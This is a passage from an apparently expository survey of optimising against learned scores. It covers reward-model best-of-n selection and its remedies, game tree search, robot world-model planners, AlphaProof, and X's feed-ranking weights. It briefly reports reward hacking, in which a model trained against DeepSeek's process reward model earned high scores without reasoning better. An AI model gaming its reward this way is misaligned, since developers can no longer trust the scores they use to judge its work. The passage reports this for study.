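Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a question the 2022 work had left open. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts.

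The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. The fits of the two logarithmic formulas differed clearly only for the larger proxies.

Their theory treats answers as draws from a bell curve and sets a ceiling on the average gain of

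σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. When data are the limit, developers have to go from about a thousand comparisons to about a million to raise the ceiling by 40 per cent (taking p as 1). Allowing more KL than the data support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human judges either.

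### How often real systems decline

Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so they did not need stand-in judges. The answers came from the public pools of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which hold 32 answers per prompt in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of model and task.

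In 59 of the 65 cases, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B was the only reward model with which correctness clearly rose and then fell, peaking at n = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start. With InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct solution 17.1 percentage points less often than choosing one at random. Correctness fell by 7.6 points even with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

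Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations almost as well as a statistic based only on the top scores. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who rely on benchmarks, although the comparison is imprecise because there were so few failures.

The researchers also generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored each answer together with its question, correctness did not clearly decline as n increased. When it scored the answer alone, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the failure.

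Best-of-n selection does worse with weaker reward models and larger n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an open reward model called OASST to pick the best answer from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. On a hard set of general reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Declines therefore also occur outside programming, and the low rate that Gui and colleagues found applies to their reward models and to n of at most 32 on most tasks.

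### Is best-of-n the best use of the answers?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that developers who can generate many answers but have an imperfect score can in general do better than picking the top-scoring answer. They measure *regret*, the shortfall in expected true value compared with some better policy, and relate it to ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers, and the *coverage coefficient* C, which is high when the better policy relies on answers that the base policy rarely gives. For a policy that always gives the good answer in our example, C is 1/0.14, or about 7.1.

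Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

C/n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include an answer as good as the better policy's. The second grows because selection can multiply the probability of any answer by up to n. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on rare answers, the average squared error can then be n times as large on the selected answers as on ordinary ones. The n that best balances the two terms gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n can't improve on that rate. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to ε. With ε at 0.001, and again ignoring constants, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 at the theoretical limit.

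Raising n helps find better answers but also weakens the protection against errors in the score. Huang and colleagues propose a method that controls these two effects separately. They also show that a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the limit if the better policy never makes any answer much more likely than the base policy does. They consider this condition too strict for most language models.

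Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, reached a more favourable verdict a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block object to both earlier measures. Developers train reward models on comparisons, so nobody observes a true numerical reward, and its expected value is partly made up. Doubling every score also changes the squared error, but not the answer that best-of-n picks. They therefore measure how often the system's answer beats one from the base policy, and count the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly as its errors. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the method that Huang and colleagues proposed can be arbitrarily worse than Sriraman and Block's own new variant.

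The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. A win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, so it suits a writing assistant better than a system whose rare mistakes do serious harm. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for both. Sriraman and Block add that in the 2025 experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated method, either by being more accurate or by needing fewer answers.

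According to both papers, too large an n does harm. Choosing n well is difficult in practice because the best value depends on the prompt and on errors that the developers haven't found. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know this value in advance.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues used half of each task's prompts to decide whether to set a cap and at what value, and the other half to measure the effect. Compared with always taking the best of 32, the caps raised correctness by 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the six bad ones. The method needs prompts with known correct answers, and its results don't extend to any n larger than the number of answers tested. A related approach, *hedging*, tunes the strength of selection to the point where true reward peaks, so it also requires some measurement of true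 reward.

Soft best-of-n keeps the n answers but picks among them at random, favouring higher scores. Aminian and colleagues give each candidate a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0 this is a random choice, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. (With many candidates it approximates the exponential tilt, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.) They prove that the KL divergence is at most

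ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−β)) )

which never exceeds β, however large n becomes. In our example with β = 5 and unlimited answers, the falsehood comes up 9 per cent of the time and the average true value settles at 0.627. That is below the 0.741 of ordinary best-of-n at its ideal n, but ordinary best-of-n falls to zero with unlimited answers. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a version based on ranks gained 9.2 points over best-of-32 on the six bad combinations, the same as the caps.

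*Pessimism* means trusting a high score less when it is uncertain. The method of Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies an answer's base probability by

max(0, (s − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever threshold makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers scoring below λ drop out, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line, so a slightly higher score can't take over completely. The program draws one set of answers to estimate λ. It then goes through a second set, accepting or rejecting each answer at random in line with its weight. Extra answers make the result more precise without making the selection more aggressive.

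This rule, applied to the four answers with β = 0.05, multiplies the good answer's probability by 6.1 and the falsehood's by 10.1. The good answer then comes up 85 per cent of the time and the average true value is 0.791, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. But at β = 0.001 the threshold rises to 0.9, above the good answer's score of 0.8, and the rule returns only the falsehood. Developers must still tune β, but they no longer have to retune it when they buy more computing time.

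Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. Their own method, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so the program subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

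| Accuracy at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard general reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column comes from a selector that ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar answer. It comes close to the combined method on GSM8K and beats it on the other two sets, even though Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. Much of the benefit came from avoiding strange answers, and on the two harder sets, adding the reward model's score made the choice worse. A stronger reward model might contribute more.

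Filtering answers for safety before ranking them doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the ranking can favour the answers that the filter wrongly let through.

### Use in commercial models

Developers use best-of-n both in training and at run time. In training, the selected answers can become examples for the chatbot to imitate. The chatbot then gives such answers at the first attempt, so the finished product needs no selector. Aminian and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as a model trained this way.

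When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported results with and without run-time selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that require a model to repair real software. With one attempt per problem, Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2 per cent, averaged over ten trials. For a separate "high compute" result, the model made several attempts at each problem in parallel. Anthropic discarded those that broke the software's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score to 82.0 per cent, removing about a fifth of the failures.

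This procedure combines a verifier with a learned objective. The tests reject plainly broken programs regardless of their scores from the scoring model, which should help in the domain where Gui and colleagues found their failures. But Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attempts or say how much of the gain came from the tests and how much from the scoring model. It also gives only one high-compute result, so we can't tell whether more attempts would have helped or hurt.

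The 82.0 per cent figure applies to a benchmark setting, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't say that customers' ordinary requests go through the same selector. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its researchers were experimenting with parallel attempts but that the method wasn't available in the deployed model. The researchers had tried choosing among attempts by majority vote, which needs no learned score, and by using a second language model or a learned scoring function.

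Google sold a parallel method, Deep Think, to customers. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) announced it for subscribers to the AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day. Their version was faster than the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which took hours over a problem, but it reached only bronze level in Google's own tests.

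It isn't clear that Deep Think was a best-of-n system. Google says the model generates many ideas at once, considers them together and sometimes revises or combines them before answering. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae, a Google DeepMind researcher, on parallel chains of thought that "can integrate with each other". Neither account mentions a scoring model. If the final answer merges several drafts, it may not be one of the n candidates, and the formulas for quantiles and KL no longer apply. The network might also compare ideas internally, without producing a separate score to inspect.

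The evidence about OpenAI's models of the same period is second-hand. Interconnects cites reporting that o1 pro ran some kind of search over parallel answers, and remarks by OpenAI employees that o3 used a learned verifier to pick answers, at least in programming. Even if the remarks are accurate, they don't establish whether o3 did this for paying customers or only in benchmark runs.

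## Tree search and planning with learned models

Unlike best-of-n selection, which scores only finished answers, tree search also scores unfinished ones, so a program can drop a bad line early and use its computing time on better ones. The best-known examples are DeepMind's game programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In 100 games of chess at a minute a move, AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, a champion program of the time, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

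For any position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). Ordinary program code uses both to run the search.

### One round of the search

In each round, or *simulation*, the program adds one position to a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores a visit count N(s, a), an average value Q(s, a) and the policy's probability P(s, a). A simulation has four steps.

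1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under the PUCT rule (below) until it leaves the tree.
2. *Expand.* It adds the new position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* It runs the network once on that position to get a value and a probability for each possible next move.
4. *Back up.* It adds the value to the running average of every move on the path and raises their visit counts by one. For the opponent's moves it reverses the scale, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

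The PUCT score of a move is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

where ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is an exploration bonus for moves that the policy likes but the search has rarely tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set c to 1.25 + ln((ΣN + 19,653)/19,652), which is still only 1.29 after 800 simulations.

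Suppose a program has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves, and values range from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Move | Policy probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.106 | 0.706 |
| B | 0.35 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.169 | 0.719 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.505 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because the program has tried B too few times relative to the probability the policy gives it. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.81, B's average rises to 0.56 and the following simulation goes to B again. If the network gives it 0.29, B's average falls to 0.54 and the following simulation goes to A.

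AlphaZero maximises the PUCT score at every step of every simulation. When the simulations run out, it plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher average value from only a few visits.

### How the search trains the network

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of every game against itself. Each game gave the network two lessons for each position, which Silver and colleagues combine in one loss:

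loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + a penalty on large weights

Here v is the network's value estimate, z is the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win), p(a) is the policy's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of search visits that went to that move. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so training moves the policy's probabilities towards the search's visit shares. In the example, A received 70 per cent of the visits and B 25 per cent, so training would raise the policy's probability for A from 0.60 towards 0.70 and lower B's from 0.35 towards 0.25.

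The next search starts from this better policy and wastes fewer simulations, so it usually produces better results, which are then used to train the policy further. This is amortised optimisation in which a direct optimiser supplies the training targets. It can run for a long time without drifting because the rules of the game determine the game outcome z, so z is not an estimate. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours.

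### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues built next, uses a learned model for all three tasks. One network turns the board or the screen into an internal state. A second predicts the next state and any immediate reward from an internal state and a possible action. A third predicts the policy and the value from an internal state.

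MuZero's internal states don't have to correspond to real positions, because training penalises only wrong predictions of rewards, values and policies over five imagined steps. The search uses the list of legal moves only at the current position, not further down the tree. It can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should have learned to keep predicting the same result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. But longer searches helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and kept improving with up to 10 seconds, as did AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, performance rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the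 Atari model was less accurate. The decline is far milder than those that best-of-n selection can cause, although the searches had a fixed upper limit and no opponent was looking for errors.

MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's first choice. By the end of training, the network had learned much of what the search found, whether as stored responses or as some form of planning inside the network.

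### The optimiser's curse

A program that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that option's value. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a position has ten moves, all truly worth 0.5. The value network's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65. With 100 moves, it would average about 0.75. The network has no bias towards any move, but by taking the highest estimate, the program selects the move whose value is most overestimated.

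If all the moves are equally good, the program overestimates the value of its choice but loses nothing by choosing it. When some estimates are less reliable than others, however, it will sometimes choose a worse move. Suppose nine moves are worth 0.5, with errors of 0.02, and a tenth is worth 0.4, with an error of 0.2. The program will choose the tenth, the worst of them, about a quarter of the time. Wide gaps between the true values reduce the problem, because a clearly better move can rank first without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) to their original simulations confirms that the average disappointment shrinks as these gaps widen.

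Tree search reduces the curse by averaging many evaluations for each move, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. The table below uses the ten equal moves again. In the second column, each position below a move has an independent error of 0.1. In the third, the total error is still 0.1, but it combines an error of 0.06 shared by all the positions below that move with an independent error of 0.08 for each position.

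| Positions averaged per move | Highest estimate, independent errors | Highest estimate, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.515 | 0.593 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.592 |

Silver and colleagues suggest that one reason Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks is that it averages their evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish used, assumes that each side picks its best move and so carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. Errors in Monte Carlo tree search don't cancel completely, because the PUCT rule sends most simulations to the moves with high estimates. With unlimited simulations, the averages approach the value under best play by both sides, which alpha-beta also computes.

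Deeper search can remove errors that averaging leaves, because it reaches positions that are easier to judge, including finished games that the rules score exactly. Suppose a Go network wrongly judges a large group of stones to be safe. The group is still on the board in almost every position the search examines, so the same mistake affects all of them, and averaging a thousand evaluations won't correct it. The search has to look far enough ahead to see the capture, which it may never do if the capture is 40 moves away. A small amount of search may not expose the error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained against the Go program KataGo with KataGo's search switched off. The opponent still won 88 per cent of games when KataGo ran a search of 8 visits per move.

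### Planning for a robot arm

Unlike a board game, which offers a finite list of moves, a robot arm can move any distance in any direction. A planner for such a system usually samples possible action sequences, predicts the result of each with a learned *world model*, and scores the results with a cost function. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this *receding-horizon planning* or model-predictive control. Replanning corrects small mistakes as they occur, but the robot may also abandon a plan it made a moment earlier.

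*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes such a planner in detail. V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta, trained to predict abstract representations of the hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. The researchers froze its encoder and trained a second network of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a human-controlled robot arm. This network takes the current representation, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the next representation. The combined system is called V-JEPA 2-AC ("action-conditioned").

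The user specifies a task with a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a sequence of movements is

cost = | predicted representation after the movements − representation of the goal photograph |

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers chose this formula, but both of the things it compares come from learned networks, so it is still a learned objective.

The planner minimises its objective with the *cross-entropy method*. It starts with a bell curve for each coordinate of each movement, draws a few hundred candidate sequences from these curves and scores them all. It then recentres and narrows the curves around the best candidates and draws again. After several rounds it takes the centres of the curves as its plan. In one timed comparison, the planner drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds and looked one step ahead, which took 16 seconds per movement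 on one graphics card.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human operators and doesn't search.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
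| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, these percentages are rough, but the advantage on cups is too large to be due to chance. A second comparison used the same planning method with Cosmos, a video-generation model, as the world model. Planning took 4 minutes per movement, so moving one object would have taken over an hour. The robot reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials but never picked up and placed an object. Planning with Cosmos used only 80 candidates per round, so the difference in results could come from the quality of the model, the amount of search, or both.

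The researchers also gave the system considerable help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm's axes point. Planning a long task without intermediate photographs is harder because prediction errors accumulate with every imagined step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

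Even for a simple movement, the action with the lowest cost wasn't exactly the right one. In one test, the researchers plotted the cost of every sideways and forward movement, and the lowest point was in the right direction but only about half as far as the arm needed to go. A system that replans after each movement can cover the remaining distance on the next step, but one that carried out a whole plan without checking its progress would stop short.

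### How planners find a model's errors

Engineers train a world model to keep its average prediction error low on the kinds of movement in its training data, but a planner can consider action sequences outside those data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences where the model's error happens to be favourable. The planner may therefore choose a sequence unlike any in the data over a sound, familiar one because the model wrongly predicts that the unfamiliar sequence has a lower cost. This is the optimiser's curse with thousands of options, including some that the model was not trained to predict accurately.

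Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans. Its model predicts the cost of 999 of them perfectly, and the lowest of those costs is 5. The model predicts a cost of 0 for the remaining plan, whose true cost is 50. The average error is only 0.05, yet the planner chooses the bad plan every time. If the model instead overestimated every cost by 10, the average error would be 200 times as large, but the planner would always choose the best plan. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary training, which rewards accurate predictions of futures in the data, from planning, which requires correctly ranking alternatives that mostly never happened.

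*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss is limited by the largest gap, ε, between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. The chosen plan's true cost is at most ε above its predicted cost. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan, whose predicted cost is at most ε above its true cost. The planner therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best plan. In the example ε is 50, so the bound is 100, which is too large to be useful even though the average error is tiny.

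One remedy is to restrict the search to plans on which the model is likely to be reliable. V-JEPA 2 limits each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* adds a second prediction of the final state to the cost, so that an error in one prediction has less influence, and then adjusts the chosen actions to stay within permitted limits. These measures resemble a cap on n in best-of-n selection because they sacrifice some good options to exclude those with unreliable scores.

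### Replacing the sampler with a learned planner

Several groups have since tried to avoid scoring thousands of candidates for each action. RP1, the system in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), starts with one plan and improves it in steps. At each step it runs the plan through the world model, scores the predicted result and calculates how small changes to the actions would affect the score. A learned network uses this to revise the plan. RP1 matched or beat the best existing planners on three simulated tasks with 9 runs of the world model per decision, compared with 9,000 for its strongest competitor.

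*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and reports that its method makes decisions 3 to 49 times faster than planners that search. Success rates ranged from 92 per cent on a task with a simulated cube to 100 per cent on two simpler tasks. The training also includes a penalty that keeps the proposed actions close to realistic ones.

RP1 is semi-amortised in Amos's sense, since it still uses the score when it acts. A planner that considers fewer candidates has fewer chances to encounter an error in the world model. However, a planner trained against a faulty world model could learn to produce plans that exploit the model's faults. Simulated benchmarks where planners already succeed more than nine times in ten are a weak test of this risk.

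### Tree search over language

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's method while developing its reasoning model R1, but the attempt failed. The method looks suited to improving a language model because mathematical arguments, like games, unfold in steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is unusually frank about why it didn't work.

DeepSeek's researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged reasoning steps. A value model guided a Monte Carlo tree search over these steps, and the researchers then trained both models on the answers the search found, hoping to repeat the cycle as AlphaZero had. One of the two problems that stopped them was the number of possible continuations. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, so there are at most about 47 million sequences of three moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has a million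 billion sequences of three tokens, and R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on one set of competition problems. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each step, but the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning as a result.

The other problem was the value model, which guides every step of the search. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged unfinished reasoning accurately, and without an accurate one the cycle of improvement didn't start.

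Process reward models had related problems. The researchers found it difficult to define a step in general reasoning, and even harder to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Using a learned reward model to score steps also led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to earn high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the reward model to prevent this took more computing time.

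DeepSeek says these failures don't show that the methods can't work. It found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search at run time, and it says tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. It struggled to use either method to keep improving the model itself.

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method for mathematics, programming and logic. It had the model write long answers, checked the final results with fixed rules and reinforced the answers that passed. The model learned to check its work, go back and try alternatives within a single answer, so part of the search moved from the program code into the model's writing. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1 got 79.8 per cent of answers right at the first attempt. Majority voting over several attempts raised this to 86.7 per cent. At least one of 64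 attempts was right on 90.0 per cent of the problems, which is the score a perfect verifier would achieve by choosing among them.

A later system suggests that DeepSeek's failure was partly due to its method. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search inside reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It reports an average accuracy of 62.95 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, a record for models of 1.5 billion parameters, with 5.7 times less computing time. However, that model is hundreds of times smaller than R1, and the problem DeepSeek described was specifically in scaling the method up.

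### Search with a proof checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The gold-medal threshold was 29.

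A Lean proof consists of *tactics*, commands such as applying a known theorem or splitting a problem into cases. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes what remains to be proved and proposes tactics. Lean rejects invalid tactics and applies the others, returning a new list of things to prove after each one. The network estimates how promising each new state is, and a PUCT-type search rule selects where to search next. The network samples six tactics at a time (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, supplement). This keeps the search tree narrow, although the program can sample more tactics at states it visits often.

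For training, the system automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean (Nature Asia, 2025). Some translated statements were bound to be false, and in the main training run AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues added *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which the system trains further on variants of the target problem. The solve rates below are for past Olympiad problems, with computing time measured on Google's AI chips (TPUs).

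| Computing time per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with further training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with further training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Solve rates in all three subjects were still rising after a 360,000-fold increase in computing time. A learned score would be unlikely to remain reliable under so much optimisation, but AlphaProof also has a proof checker, Lean. If its value network is too optimistic about a line of argument, the search wastes time there, but Lean still won't accept a false proof. A longer search can therefore find more proofs without losing any it has already found. The invented example with four answers shows the same effect. With 64 samples, best-of-n selection by the reward model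 gave an average true value of 0.473. If a verifier removed the flattering falsehoods first, the average would be 0.900, because at least one of the 64 samples would almost certainly be a good answer.

The checker also keeps the training data clean, because each proof the search finds is a correct example for the network. Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately and displays exactly what remains to be proved. DeepSeek could check final answers too, but nothing could certify a half-finished argument in ordinary language, so its search depended on the value model at every step.

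A verifier doesn't guarantee that the search will find a proof. AlphaProof still failed on about four in five combinatorics problems with its largest budget. A verifier also doesn't guarantee that a changed method will solve more problems. On geometry problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the solve rate fell from 39.5 per cent with the 12-hour search to 30.0 per cent with the 50-day version, which included further training. Lean also checks only the formal statement it receives, so if the translation into Lean changes a problem's meaning, the system can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

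## Ranking feeds and adverts by predicted value

Social media feeds have no counterpart to AlphaProof's proof checker, because no fixed rule can establish that a post was worth reading. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that users of X (formerly Twitter) write about 400 million posts a day, of which each user reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see adverts, but that aim is too general to determine which of two posts to show someone. Platforms therefore predict how each user will react to each post and rank the posts by those predictions. They did this for very large audiences well before chatbot developers began using best-of-n selection.

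### A weighted sum of predicted reactions

For each user and post, a neural network estimates the probability of several reactions, such as a like, a reply or a complaint. Ordinary program code multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ w(reaction) × P(reaction | user, post)

The program then sorts the posts by score. The network learns the probabilities from records of what users did, while engineers choose the weights.

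This score is an expected utility. An outcome is everything a user does in response to a post, and its utility is the sum of the weights of those reactions. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, doing both has a utility of 5.5. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the expected utility equals the score above, even if likes and replies tend to occur together. As with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the weights determine which gambles are equally good, so the program treats a certain like and a one-in-ten chance of a reply as equivalent.

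In the invented example below, one user might see either of two posts. The weights are ones that X published in August 2026.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A, a friend's photograph | Post B, a provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| **Score** | | **0.107** | **0.090** |
| **Score if a reply is worth 13.5** | | **0.192** | **0.430** |

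Post A's score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.107, so it ranks first. If we raise the weight of a reply to 13.5, the figure Twitter published in 2023, Post B ranks well above Post A. The order reverses at a weight of about 5.5. The network's predictions are the same in both cases, and each ranking follows from its weights.

Errors in the probabilities are easier to correct than errors in the weights. If the network overestimates how many people will reply to a post, the program shows the post, few people reply, and engineers can train the network on that result. But records of what people did can't correct a weight that overstates how much a reply is worth to them. The formula also gives a grateful reply and a furious one the same weight.

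### What X has published

Twitter first published its ranking formula in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today gives a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The company had promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today reports that it never did.

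PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X released the code of a new system on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks. The 2023 system used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained images and how many followers its author had (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). The new system uses Phoenix, a network adapted from the language model Grok-1, to predict a user's reactions from their history of likes, replies and shares. X (2026) claims in its documentation to have removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb.

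X's January release of its algorithm left out the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*. Outsiders could see that the program added up predicted reactions, but not how much each one counted. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that a repost had a weight of 1, and a reply, a quotation or a share by direct message had a weight of 5. Copying the link had a weight of 20, 40 times that of a like. The negative weights were larger in magnitude, at −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

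X's ranking program multiplies the weight for each reaction by the probability that the viewer will react that way, not by the number of people who have already done so. Some users concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. X's engineers added an explanation to the code the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on reports would have no noticeable effect. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 per cent chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

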